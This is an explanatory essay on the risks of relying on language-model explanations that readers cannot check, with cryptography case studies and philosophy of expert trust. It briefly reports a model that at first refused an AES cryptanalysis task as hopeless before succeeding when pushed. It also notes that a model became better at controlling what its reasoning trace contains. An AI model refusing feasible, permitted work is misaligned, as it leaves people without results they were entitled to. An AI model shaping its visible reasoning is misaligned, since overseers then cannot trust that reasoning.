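# Trusting language model explanations one cannot check, and the risks for less experienced professionals

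## What it means to rely on an explanation one cannot check

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Companies train these models on very large collections of text, mostly from the web, and offer them as chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Many people ask chatbots to explain things, such as what a contract clause commits them to or why a patient should not take two medicines together. Often they ask because they lack the knowledge they would need to check the answer. A wrong explanation can be as well written as a right one, and a person who believes it may act on it, sometimes on behalf of a client or patient.

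*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Nothing in this step tests whether the sentence is true. Many current systems first search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input. This helps, but the model can still misreport a page it cites.

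An explanation here means text a model gives to show why its answer is right or how something works. Models explain their answers partly because people ask them to, and partly because developers train them to give the kind of answer people prefer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's strongest models, describes training models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. This chain of thought is called the reasoning trace, and users often see only a summary of it. A post-hoc explanation is one the model writes after its answer, to justify it.

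### What there is to judge

Suppose a trainee pharmacist asks a chatbot whether a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can also take clarithromycin, an antibiotic. The chatbot answers no and explains that clarithromycin blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and can damage muscle. The answer is right, and the explanation supports it because its statements are true and the answer follows from them.

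The chatbot could also correctly answer no but falsely explain that clarithromycin speeds up the breakdown of simvastatin and leaves the patient's cholesterol untreated. A trainee who believes this explanation may conclude that a higher dose of simvastatin would solve the problem, when it would make it worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, points out that a correct explanation can also accompany a wrong answer.

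Even the true explanation, the one about the blocked enzyme, may not describe how the model reached its answer. The model may have relied instead on the two drug names appearing together in many warnings in its training text. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and plausible if it seems coherent and convincing to a human reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats these as separate qualities and adds a third, utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do, such as decide more accurately.

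The word "faithful" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that research on false output often uses it for text that agrees with what the user supplied, such as a summary that sticks to the document. It can also describe an explanation that accurately reports the model's own reasoning.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that models give plausible explanations of their own answers by default because of how developers train them, and that unfaithful explanations can lead to wrong treatment when doctors accept them without a sanity check. This seems right, but an unfaithful explanation does not harm the pharmacist's patient if the answer and the pharmacology are correct. The harm comes when people take the explanation as evidence that the model reasoned its way to the answer,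 and use it to decide when to overrule the model. Readers cannot treat a reasoning trace as a transcript of the model's reasoning either, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better able than its predecessor to control what its trace contains.

### Hallucination and checking

A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact. *New Sources of Inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees that power computers as if it were true. That source existed, but in other cases the model invents the source as well. Shao stresses that hallucinations involve no intent to deceive, and so none of the motives people look for when they suspect a lie.

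Checking an answer means testing it in a way that does not depend on the model's own account of it. The trainee can look up the two drugs in a reference work or ask a senior colleague, and a programmer can run the code. Rereading the explanation, however carefully, is not checking, and neither is asking the same chatbot whether it is sure. A cited source allows a check only if the reader opens it and understands it well enough to see whether it supports the claim.

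Relying on an explanation one cannot check is different from failing to check one that could be checked. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a model had invented. Any of those lawyers could have looked the cases up. A person who asks how an encryption scheme works and gets a subtly wrong account may have no such easy test, and a rule to "always verify" is then little help.

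### Trust, reliance and two opposite errors

To rely on an explanation is to act on it, which people can do without trusting it. A tired junior doctor may distrust a chatbot and still follow its suggestion because there is no time to do anything else. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that lead people to rely on AI, and Raees and Papangelis note that people may rely on a system they have little confidence in because they have to use it. So a survey of how much people trust AI does not measure how often they act on wrong answers.

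Overreliance is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting an answer that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance more broadly, to include handing over decisions that people ought to keep for themselves, but cases that fit the narrow definition are easier to count.

Underreliance gets less attention, but it can also do harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths. Sadeddine and colleagues describe a randomised study from 2024 in which ChatGPT, working alone on complex case histories, reasoned better than doctors did with or without its help. They suggest that the doctors may have resisted good advice. The doctors may also not have known how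 to use the tool well.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is worse than underreliance, at least in patient care, because a health worker who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose, whereas caution is usually safe. This holds when the worker has a decent alternative, such as her own training or a colleague, but it holds less well as models improve, because the alternative may then be less accurate than the model.

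Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over one's own judgment or other evidence. It is one cause of overreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes how users can follow AI advice over an expert's recommendation, even when the advice contradicts clear evidence. But people can also overrely without this bias. The trainee who has never learned about the liver enzyme has no judgment of her own to override, so telling her to think harder will not help much.

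Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated person who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers gets about ninety right. The idea applies to both the confidence a model states and the confidence a reader feels. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models from 2025 tended to sound confident by default and could not reliably signal when they were unsure.

### The four outcomes in numbers

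An answer is right or wrong, and the reader accepts or rejects it. The table shows invented counts for one reader and 1,000 answers.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 855 | 85 (underreliance) | 940 |
| Answer is wrong | 45 (overreliance) | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false acceptance rate describes how well the reader catches errors, while false trust also depends on how often the model makes them. The two are easy to confuse, but if readers in an experiment accept three quarters of the wrong answers, it does not follow that three quarters of the answers they accept are wrong.

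In the table, this reader made the appropriate choice 870 times (855 plus 15), while someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have done so 940 times. Raees and Papangelis warn that when a system is accurate, people can score well by mere compliance, without telling right advice from wrong. The reader's scepticism caught 15 wrong answers but also led them to reject 85 right ones, so it was worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one (85 divided by 15 is 5.7). That may well be true of a wrong dose, but it probably isn't true of a wrong date in a school essay.

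Researchers can measure reliance more finely by having participants answer before they see the AI's advice and then letting them revise, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. This shows how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who began right rejected incorrect advice. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a participant recognized that advice was bad or merely happened to disagree with it. The design fits the present topic imperfectly, though, because a person who asks for an explanation of something unfamiliar often has no first answer. The table also treats every answer as simply right or wrong, although long explanations are often right in most places and wrong in one.

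### Laypeople, less experienced professionals and experts

A layperson has no training in the subject, may not follow the technical parts of an explanation, and is usually asking for themselves. An expert can check the explanation against what they already know and has a good chance of noticing a wrong step if they take the time.

The less experienced professional stands between them, doing skilled work and answering for it but not yet able to judge all of it unaided. Examples include a trainee pharmacist, a first-year lawyer, and a software developer who has to add encryption to a product but never studied cryptography. These people know enough vocabulary to understand an explanation and repeat it to a client or build on it, but too little to test it. One worry is that following an explanation feels much like having checked it, though whether this misleads them more than it misleads others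 is an empirical question. Either way, their situation is different because someone else bears the consequences. A patient at the pharmacy counter does not know that a chatbot was involved and could not judge its answer either.

Which group a person belongs to depends on the question. A heart surgeon is a layperson in tax law, and an experienced programmer may be a beginner in cryptography. Senior professionals can therefore also face explanations they cannot check.

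Professionals have rarely been the participants in this research. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay users or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, and about half of the papers acknowledged this as a limitation. These participants had no professional duty and little at stake, so the results may not apply to professionals.

### How many people, and how often models err

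ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The number of distinct people is probably somewhat lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that a method OpenAI described in 2025 counts accounts and browser cookies, so one person can be counted more than once.

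Models now err much less often than the 2023 to 2025 models that most published studies tested. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's measured hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), GPT-5 had made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time a year earlier, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. The 2025 and 2026 figures do not form a single series, so the difference between 9.6% and 12.2% does not show that models got worse.

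Averages like these are a poor guide to any one question because error rates vary a good deal by topic. Shao cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references when the questions concerned science with a broad, settled consensus. A reader who cannot judge the subject usually cannot judge how settled it is either. Even a 1% error rate would produce about 1.2 million wrong explanations a week if one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users each asked for one explanation they could not check.

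## A case from cryptography: a wrong protocol explanation that only an expert would catch

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Errors in it are unusually hard to notice, because a scheme can deliver and decrypt every message correctly without protecting any of them. A programmer can spot a faulty sorting routine from its unsorted output, but usually sees nothing wrong with faulty encryption until someone attacks it.

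In February 2023 Bill Buchanan, a professor of cryptography in Edinburgh, asked ChatGPT some basic questions about elliptic-curve cryptography. In *Don't Trust GPT*, a post on his teaching website Asecuritysite, he described an answer that looked well written and authoritative but explained its subject poorly. A reader needs to know roughly how the method works to see what was wrong with the answer.

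An elliptic curve, as cryptographers use it, is a set of points whose coordinates satisfy a certain equation. Adding two points by a fixed rule gives a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. Multiplying is quick, but on a large curve nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from the result to the number. The receiver picks a secret number d, multiplies a publicly known starting point G by it, and publishes the result, dG. The sender draws a fresh random number r, multiplies dG by it to get rdG, and sends rG along with the encrypted message. The receiver multiplies rG by d and gets the same point, rdG. Both turn that point into a key for an ordinary cipher, which encrypts the message.

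In ChatGPT's version, the sender computes a point using the receiver's public key, derives a shared secret key from the point and encrypts the message with that key. Buchanan called this acceptable for a simple answer, though it missed a lot. Among other things, it leaves out r, the sender's secret random number. Without r, the sender would be using only public information, so an eavesdropper could compute the same point and read the message. Buchanan also criticized a more mathematical answer, which used too many values called k, arrived at a k² that doesn't belong in the method, and never reached the symmetric key that encrypts the message.

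### A point that is not on the curve

Buchanan then asked for some computation on the curve y² = x³ + 7 modulo 97, where "modulo 97" means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. ChatGPT offered the point (2, 14), which is not on the curve. The left side is 14² = 196, which leaves a remainder of 2, while the right side is 2³ + 7 = 15.

The other points were wrong too. Buchanan listed the 78 correct points, starting with (1, 28), where 28² = 784 leaves a remainder of 8 and 1³ + 7 is also 8. No point on the list has 2 as its first coordinate, so changing the 14 would not have corrected ChatGPT's answer. When Buchanan had the chatbot test (2, 14), its working showed that the point was wrong, so it could carry out the test but had not done so before answering.

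Anyone who can do long division can repeat this check if they know that a point is "on the curve" only if it satisfies the equation. The missing r is harder to spot because no calculation comes out wrong. The reader has to think about what an eavesdropper could compute, and a beginner still trying to follow what the sender and receiver do is unlikely to get that far.

### A generator that repeats itself

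Models that came out two years later could still make mistakes about the most basic definitions in the field. In *AICrypto*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, most of them from 2025, on several kinds of cryptography questions. One problem, from a university exam, called for a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. The definition requires that no efficient test can tell the generator's output from a truly random string of the same length, except with an advantage that is negligible for long seeds.

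Several models gave G(x) = x‖x, which writes the seed x twice, as a generator whose output nobody could efficiently tell from a random string. The definition of a pseudorandom generator concerns the whole string, and a test that compares the two halves exposes this one at once. The claim is tempting because each half is perfectly random on its own. With the four-bit seed 1011 the output is 10111011, and the halves match, as they do for every seed. In a truly random string of eight bits they match only 16 times in 256. For a random string of 2n bits the probability is 2^-n, because each bit in the second half has one chance in two of agreeing with its counterpart in the first. With a 128-bit seed that is about 3 in 10^39, so the test separates the generator from true randomness almost perfectly.

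Some models proposed G(x) = x‖G′(x), which outputs the seed followed by the output of another generator, G′. An attacker can break this by running G′, which is public, on the first half and comparing the result with the second. The construction looks better than the previous one because the halves no longer match and G′ may be excellent. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models that made one or other of these proposals.

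The problem asked for a sound generator that fails when combined with another sound component, a keyed function whose answers look random. OpenAI's o3, at its high-effort setting, got full marks with a generator that ignores the last bit of its seed. This generator is sound because the remaining bits are still random and a good generator stretches them. The combination fails because two seeds that differ only in the last bit give the same output, so the combined function gives the same answer to two different inputs, which a random function would almost never do. A beginner could easily choose x‖x instead, because it might look better to use the whole seed.

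On another problem, several models built a one-way function by taking the inverse of a one-way function. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, so its inverse is hard to compute and easy to reverse, the opposite of what the problem required. Wang and colleagues also found proofs that looked correct at first glance but had critical flaws, which they said made grading difficult. The graders were doctoral students in cryptography with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and a developer reading a chatbot's explanation has none of these advantages.

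Models sometimes gave a correct answer with an incomplete explanation. On one problem, 15 of the 17 models constructed a correct encryption scheme, but none gave a complete proof that it was secure.

### A protocol that stood for 17 years

Each error so far breaks a definition or an equation, so a reader who knows that definition or equation can check for it. A protocol, a fixed sequence of messages between two or more parties, can fail even when every step does what it should. The standard teaching example is the public-key protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. The following is a textbook illustration, not the output of a model.

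Alice and Bob know each other's public keys and want to be sure they are talking to each other over a network that an attacker may control. Each draws a fresh random number, called a nonce, for this one conversation. The core of the protocol is three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her nonce and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob sends Alice her nonce and his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them.
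3. Alice sends Bob his nonce, encrypted so that only Bob can read it.

The natural explanation of why this is secure goes as follows. Only Bob can open the first message, so when Alice gets her nonce back, she knows that Bob has answered. Only Alice can open the second message, so when Bob gets his nonce back, he knows that he is talking to Alice. Both nonces are only sent encrypted, so only Alice and Bob know them and can use them to make a secret key. And because the nonces are new each time, an attacker gains nothing by replaying old messages.

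These sentences all sound right, and a developer could repeat them to a client in good conscience. In 1995 Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, published an attack on the protocol. The attacker, here called Mallory, is an ordinary user of the network with his own public key. The attack begins when Alice starts an honest conversation with him.

| Step | From and to | Contents | Who can read it |
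|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Mallory | Alice's nonce and her name | Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory, posing as Alice, to Bob | Alice's nonce and her name | Bob |
| 3 | Bob to "Alice"; Mallory intercepts it | Alice's nonce and Bob's nonce | Alice |
| 4 | Mallory to Alice | Bob's message, passed on unopened | Alice |
| 5 | Alice to Mallory | Bob's nonce | Mallory |
| 6 | Mallory, posing as Alice, to Bob | Bob's nonce | Bob |

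Mallory cannot read the message he intercepts in step 3, so he forwards it to Alice. It contains her nonce and a new one, so it looks to her like the reply she is expecting from him. She decrypts it and, following the protocol, sends the new nonce back to Mallory encrypted with his key, which he can read. After step 6, Bob has completed a correct run of the protocol and believes that he shares two secret numbers with Alice, but Mallory knows both. If Bob is a bank that accepts the two numbers as proof of identity, Mallory can order payments out of Alice's account.

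Mallory has not broken any encryption. The explanation was wrong to infer from the return of Bob's nonce that Bob is talking to Alice. Bob can conclude that Alice recently decrypted his message, but not that she thought it came from him. In fact, she does not know this conversation exists. The claim that only Alice and Bob know the nonces is wrong for the same reason.

Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message, which already carries Alice's nonce and Bob's nonce. When Mallory passes this message on, Alice finds Bob's name where she expected Mallory's and stops. Mallory cannot decrypt the message to change the name, and he cannot write a replacement because he does not yet know Bob's nonce.

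The flaw went unnoticed for 17 years, even by experts who studied the protocol closely. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham himself published a formal logic for reasoning about such protocols and applied it to this one without finding the attack. The designers arguably had outsiders in mind, and Mallory is an insider with a valid key. But the natural account leaves out that assumption, so a reader has no reason to ask whether it holds. Finding the attack requires supposing that a legitimate user is dishonest and then following two conversations at once. This is tedious to do by hand, though automated protocol checkers now do it routinely.

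A current model asked about this protocol will almost certainly mention Lowe's attack, which is in the textbooks. A developer is more likely to need help with a protocol that no textbook covers, such as one a colleague designed for the company's own devices. A model could give a natural but wrong explanation of that protocol, and the developer would need to think as Lowe did to find the error.

### How good models are at cryptography in 2026

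In a March post to a cryptography mailing list, *Has quantum cryptanalysis actually achieved anything?*, Dillinger (2025) compared plausible AI answers to the work of someone who barely understood the question and checked none of the intermediate steps. This fairly described some models at the time but was already too harsh for the best of them. The table compares the top model on each part of Wang and colleagues' test with the human experts.

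| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 135 multiple-choice questions | 97.8% (o3) | 94.1% (best of three doctoral students, with a textbook) |
| 30 proofs | 85.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94.0% (average of the top five scores on each exam or assignment) |
| 150 code-breaking challenges | 56.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.2% (top ten in public contests, on 100 of the challenges) |

The scores for proofs and challenges somewhat overstate how well the models do on a single try, because Wang and colleagues gave each model three tries and counted the best result. A user who asks once doesn't know whether the answer is one of the model's better ones. Even on the easier questions, small slips led to wrong answers. GPT-4.1 worked through an RSA decryption step by step, calculated the remainder of 44² divided by 187 as 65 instead of 66, and wrongly concluded that none of the offered answers was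 right.

By the summer of 2026, models were breaking schemes that experts had designed and reviewed. The Hacker News (2026) reported on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks from July 2026. Five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between six and twelve full-strength schemes in a harder tier.

The same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard. In about 60 hours of work, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The person supervising the model knew theoretical computer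 science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, in a form weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack, but still far from practical.

The researchers on these projects also had to judge an explanation beyond their expertise. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so they could watch it work. The AES attack requires too much computation for anyone to run, so they had to check the argument itself. The model had found the attack in a week. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, which is longer than a developer with a question about a protocol will spend on the answer. Anthropic estimated that learning enough cryptography to validate the attack and write it up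 took several hundred hours.

The AES work also produced a more ordinary wrong explanation. At first the model refused to attempt the problem, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the known attacks because AES is the most studied cipher of its type. This reasoning was sensible, and many experts might have agreed with it. The researcher pushed the model to keep trying, and it found the improvement. Someone with less confidence, or less money to spend on the attempt, would probably have accepted the first answer.

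### People who check without being experts

Lukasz Olejnik is a security researcher with a doctorate in computer science, but not in cryptography or mathematics. In *AI grinding*, he recounts how he used AI to find several flaws in cryptographic schemes that other researchers had published.

One paper, submitted to a journal in May and published in August, described a way of computing on encrypted data. Olejnik began examining it that month, and the flaw surfaced within a day. The scheme hides its secret behind random noise, but for a whole family of noise distributions that the paper allows, a later encoding step removes the noise. In the usual case, anyone can then compute the secret key from the public one. Another scheme was a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, in which a person fixes a message now and reveals it later. Its checking rule allowed a certain multiplier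 to be zero, which reduces the equation to 0 = 0, so the check passes whatever message the sender reveals.

Olejnik's success is weak evidence that a non-expert can rely on a model in cryptography. He trusted none of the AI's ideas until they had survived testing, and most did not. He found that the hard part was getting rid of bad ideas, and he writes that AI can be "fluent, fast and wrong." He could work this way because a successful attack is often easy to test. If the model has found a way to compute the secret key, one can compute it and see whether it fits. There is no comparable test for a claim that a scheme is secure, because failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. Developers mostly need to know whether a scheme is secure. Olejnik was also not a beginner, and he brought in Bartosz Naskręcki, who he says knows far more algebra, to refine the results.

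Models have also helped experts check their work. Mohnblatt (2026), in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, describes a paper by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev that claimed a long-sought kind of short proof based on a standard assumption. Other cryptographers celebrated it, but within days Guan and Yogev announced a bug that they could not fix, and they later withdrew the main claim. Google's Gemini had found the bug after being told to review the paper, criticise its own review and repeat. Mohnblatt points out that nobody has reported how often this method raises false alarms. Guan and Yogev could tell that the warning was correct, but a beginner who received the same warning about a sound paper might have no way to tell that it was wrong.

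In November 2026, the gap between producing a result and being able to judge it drew public attention. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic on AI*, an Anthropic employee sent about 20 leading cryptographers a 283-page paper on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the newest encryption standards, on the eve of a workshop at MIT. They dropped their other work to analyse it overnight. Rumours then spread that AI had broken RSA-2048, which protects much of online banking. Corporate security teams had to answer their boards with few facts, and most of them could not have judged the paper even if they had seen it.

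The rumour was false. The attack Anthropic published on 30 November concerns two newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, not RSA. According to Hindustan Times' *AI didn't crack encryption that protects the internet*, it is slower than known attacks on ML-KEM at the key sizes people use. Two days later, three US agencies said that AI discoveries did affect some cryptography already in use but posed no immediate, widespread threat. The agencies named neither the methods nor the discoveries, as Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* notes, so a company's security team still could not tell whether its systems were affected.

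### What one case can show

Buchanan's exchange and the proofs in AICrypto show that a model can explain a cryptographic method fluently but make errors that only some readers can detect, but they do not show how often this happens. Buchanan wrote about ChatGPT's answers because they were bad, and few people publish posts about a chatbot's correct explanations. Errors that nobody catches also go unreported, so the published cases could overstate or understate the error rate.

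AICrypto avoids part of this problem because Wang and colleagues chose the questions before they saw the answers. But they used exam problems, which are not what a working developer asks, and the models they tested are a year or more behind the current ones. The best models of late 2026 would be very unlikely to offer x‖x as a pseudorandom generator. Their remaining errors may well be more like the Needham-Schroeder account, with every step in order but an assumption missing, though that is a guess. To test it, cryptographers would have to check every explanation in a sample of protocol explanations from current models, collected before anyone knew which were wrong.

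## Why a reader without expertise cannot tell, and when trust is still reasonable

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. A trainee pharmacist who gets a confident answer from a chatbot has much the same problem, and philosophical work on human experts helps distinguish her good reasons for believing the answer from her bad ones.

### When it is rational to rely on someone else

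In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that people can rationally believe things they cannot check. Suppose a doctor has good reasons to believe a drug is safe, and her patient has good reasons to believe that she has them. Then the patient also has good reasons to believe the drug is safe, even if he has not seen the studies, could not have carried them out and would not understand them. He needs some reason to think the doctor, or someone she relies on, has done the necessary inquiry.

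Hardwig thinks that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to people who know more. Scientists defer to one another too. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig allows some exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment if possible. He also concedes that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks.

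Hardwig's argument requires the chain of reliance to end with someone who has the evidence. When a chatbot correctly explains that clarithromycin blocks a liver enzyme, the chain runs back through its training text to the pharmacologists who measured the effect. When it invents a mechanism, nobody has that evidence, but the explanation looks the same to the reader. A model can also do the inquiry itself, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it found the attack on HAWK. So the argument does not rule out relying on a model, as long as the reader has some reason to think that answers of that kind are based on sound work.

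### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, third parties' opinions of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. A chatbot user usually has a single source and has to decide whether to accept its answer, but the same kinds of evidence are relevant to that decision.

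Much of an expert's argument consists of statements a novice cannot assess, which Goldman calls esoteric. The novice can still watch how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too.

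Neither the ability to answer objections nor fluency is much help in judging a language model's explanation. A person who can answer every objection has usually had to learn the subject, but a model can often write a plausible reply even to a correct objection. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that hallucinations often match correct answers in tone and fluency, so these qualities don't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Users may still rely on fluency. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, cite earlier work that treats algorithmic advice as a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer cannot observe. People then judge the advice by cues such as fluent language, a confident tone and a professional-looking interface.

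Agreement among experts can be strong evidence, but only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, no matter how many followers there are. In general, a second opinion helps only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Agreement between two chatbots is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. In a hypothetical case, two chatbots each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time (81 out of 82). If 60% of one chatbot's errors are also errors of the other, both are right in 86% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so when they agree they are right only 93.5% of the time. If they make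 all the same errors, the figure stays at 90%. Different companies train their models on much of the same web text, so some overlap in errors is likely. Asking the same model twice probably adds less evidence, because the second answer is likely to repeat the first one's errors.

The same problem can arise when a professional relies on a chatbot. A patient who has read a chatbot's answer at home may ask a pharmacist for a second opinion. If the pharmacist asks the same chatbot and repeats its reply, the patient believes two sources agree when there is only one. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is still an appropriate ideal for experts, even if laypeople do better to defer. The pharmacy example is one reason to agree with him.

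Exam and benchmark results are the closest thing a model has to a degree, and they give some indication of how often it is right on similar questions. They are a less reliable guide to its performance on other tasks than a person's results would be. In Wang and colleagues' cryptography test, o3 beat doctoral students on multiple-choice questions but failed to complete a proof that a person with its score would probably have managed.

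Goldman illustrates the role of interests with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot has no fee or reputation at stake, but its developer earns more if people like its answers, and training it to give answers that people prefer can make those answers reflect the developer's interest. This is a reason for caution about chatbots in general, but it does not help the trainee decide whether a particular statement about simvastatin is true.

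Goldman thinks that track record may be the best evidence of the five. A novice can sometimes use it without knowing the field, because some statements become easy to check later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. A car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can see that the car now starts. An adviser who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, and this is especially clear when there were thousands of possible answers and a lucky guess was unlikely.

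This kind of evidence also applies to language models, and in one respect it is better than for people, because testers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers, which nobody could do with a family doctor. A user's own experience is a much weaker guide. Someone who has checked 20 answers and found no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%, because a model that errs 14% of the time would still get 20 in a row right about once in 20 tries. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 correct answers in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. These figures also assume that the answers the user checked resemble the ones she cannot check, but the checked answers were probably easier.

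Track records also depend on errors coming to light. According to *Too humble for words*, the fields that favour real expertise are those where events refute wrong predictions clearly and quickly. Much programming provides such feedback, unlike cryptography. A developer who has learned to trust a chatbot on ordinary code may therefore also trust it on encryption, where her experience is little evidence of its reliability.

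Even a long and relevant record shows only how often the model is right. To decide whether this particular answer is right, the reader must rely on the explanation itself, and several lines of psychology research suggest that people judge explanations partly by features unrelated to their truth.

### Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

One such feature is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often than chance. The experiment varied only the legibility of short pieces of trivia, which are very different from a page of chatbot prose. But most people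 have little basis for judging such statements, and a reader without expertise is constantly in that position.

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people's sense of understanding often has little to do with whether an explanation is accurate. They prefer explanations that are longer or that add an empty label for the thing being explained, and chatbots produce plenty of both.

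People also overestimate what they already understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants claimed less understanding after writing their accounts than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies reported the illusion in children and experts too.

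It is less clear why people overestimate their understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they mistake knowing what a device does, or how to operate it, for knowing how its parts produce the result. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* casts some doubt on the usual view that trying to explain a zipper makes people notice the gaps in what they know about zippers. In three preregistered studies, people who had tried to explain one thing also claimed to know less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms, so the exercise may simply make people more modest.

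These experiments tested what people thought they already knew, whereas a chatbot user is reading something new. There are still reasons to expect a similar illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

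A trainee could test her understanding of an explanation by closing the chat window and writing it out. This might reveal that she hasn't understood it, but not that the explanation is false. For example, a careful student could reproduce in full the intuitive but wrong explanation of the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and bad explanations

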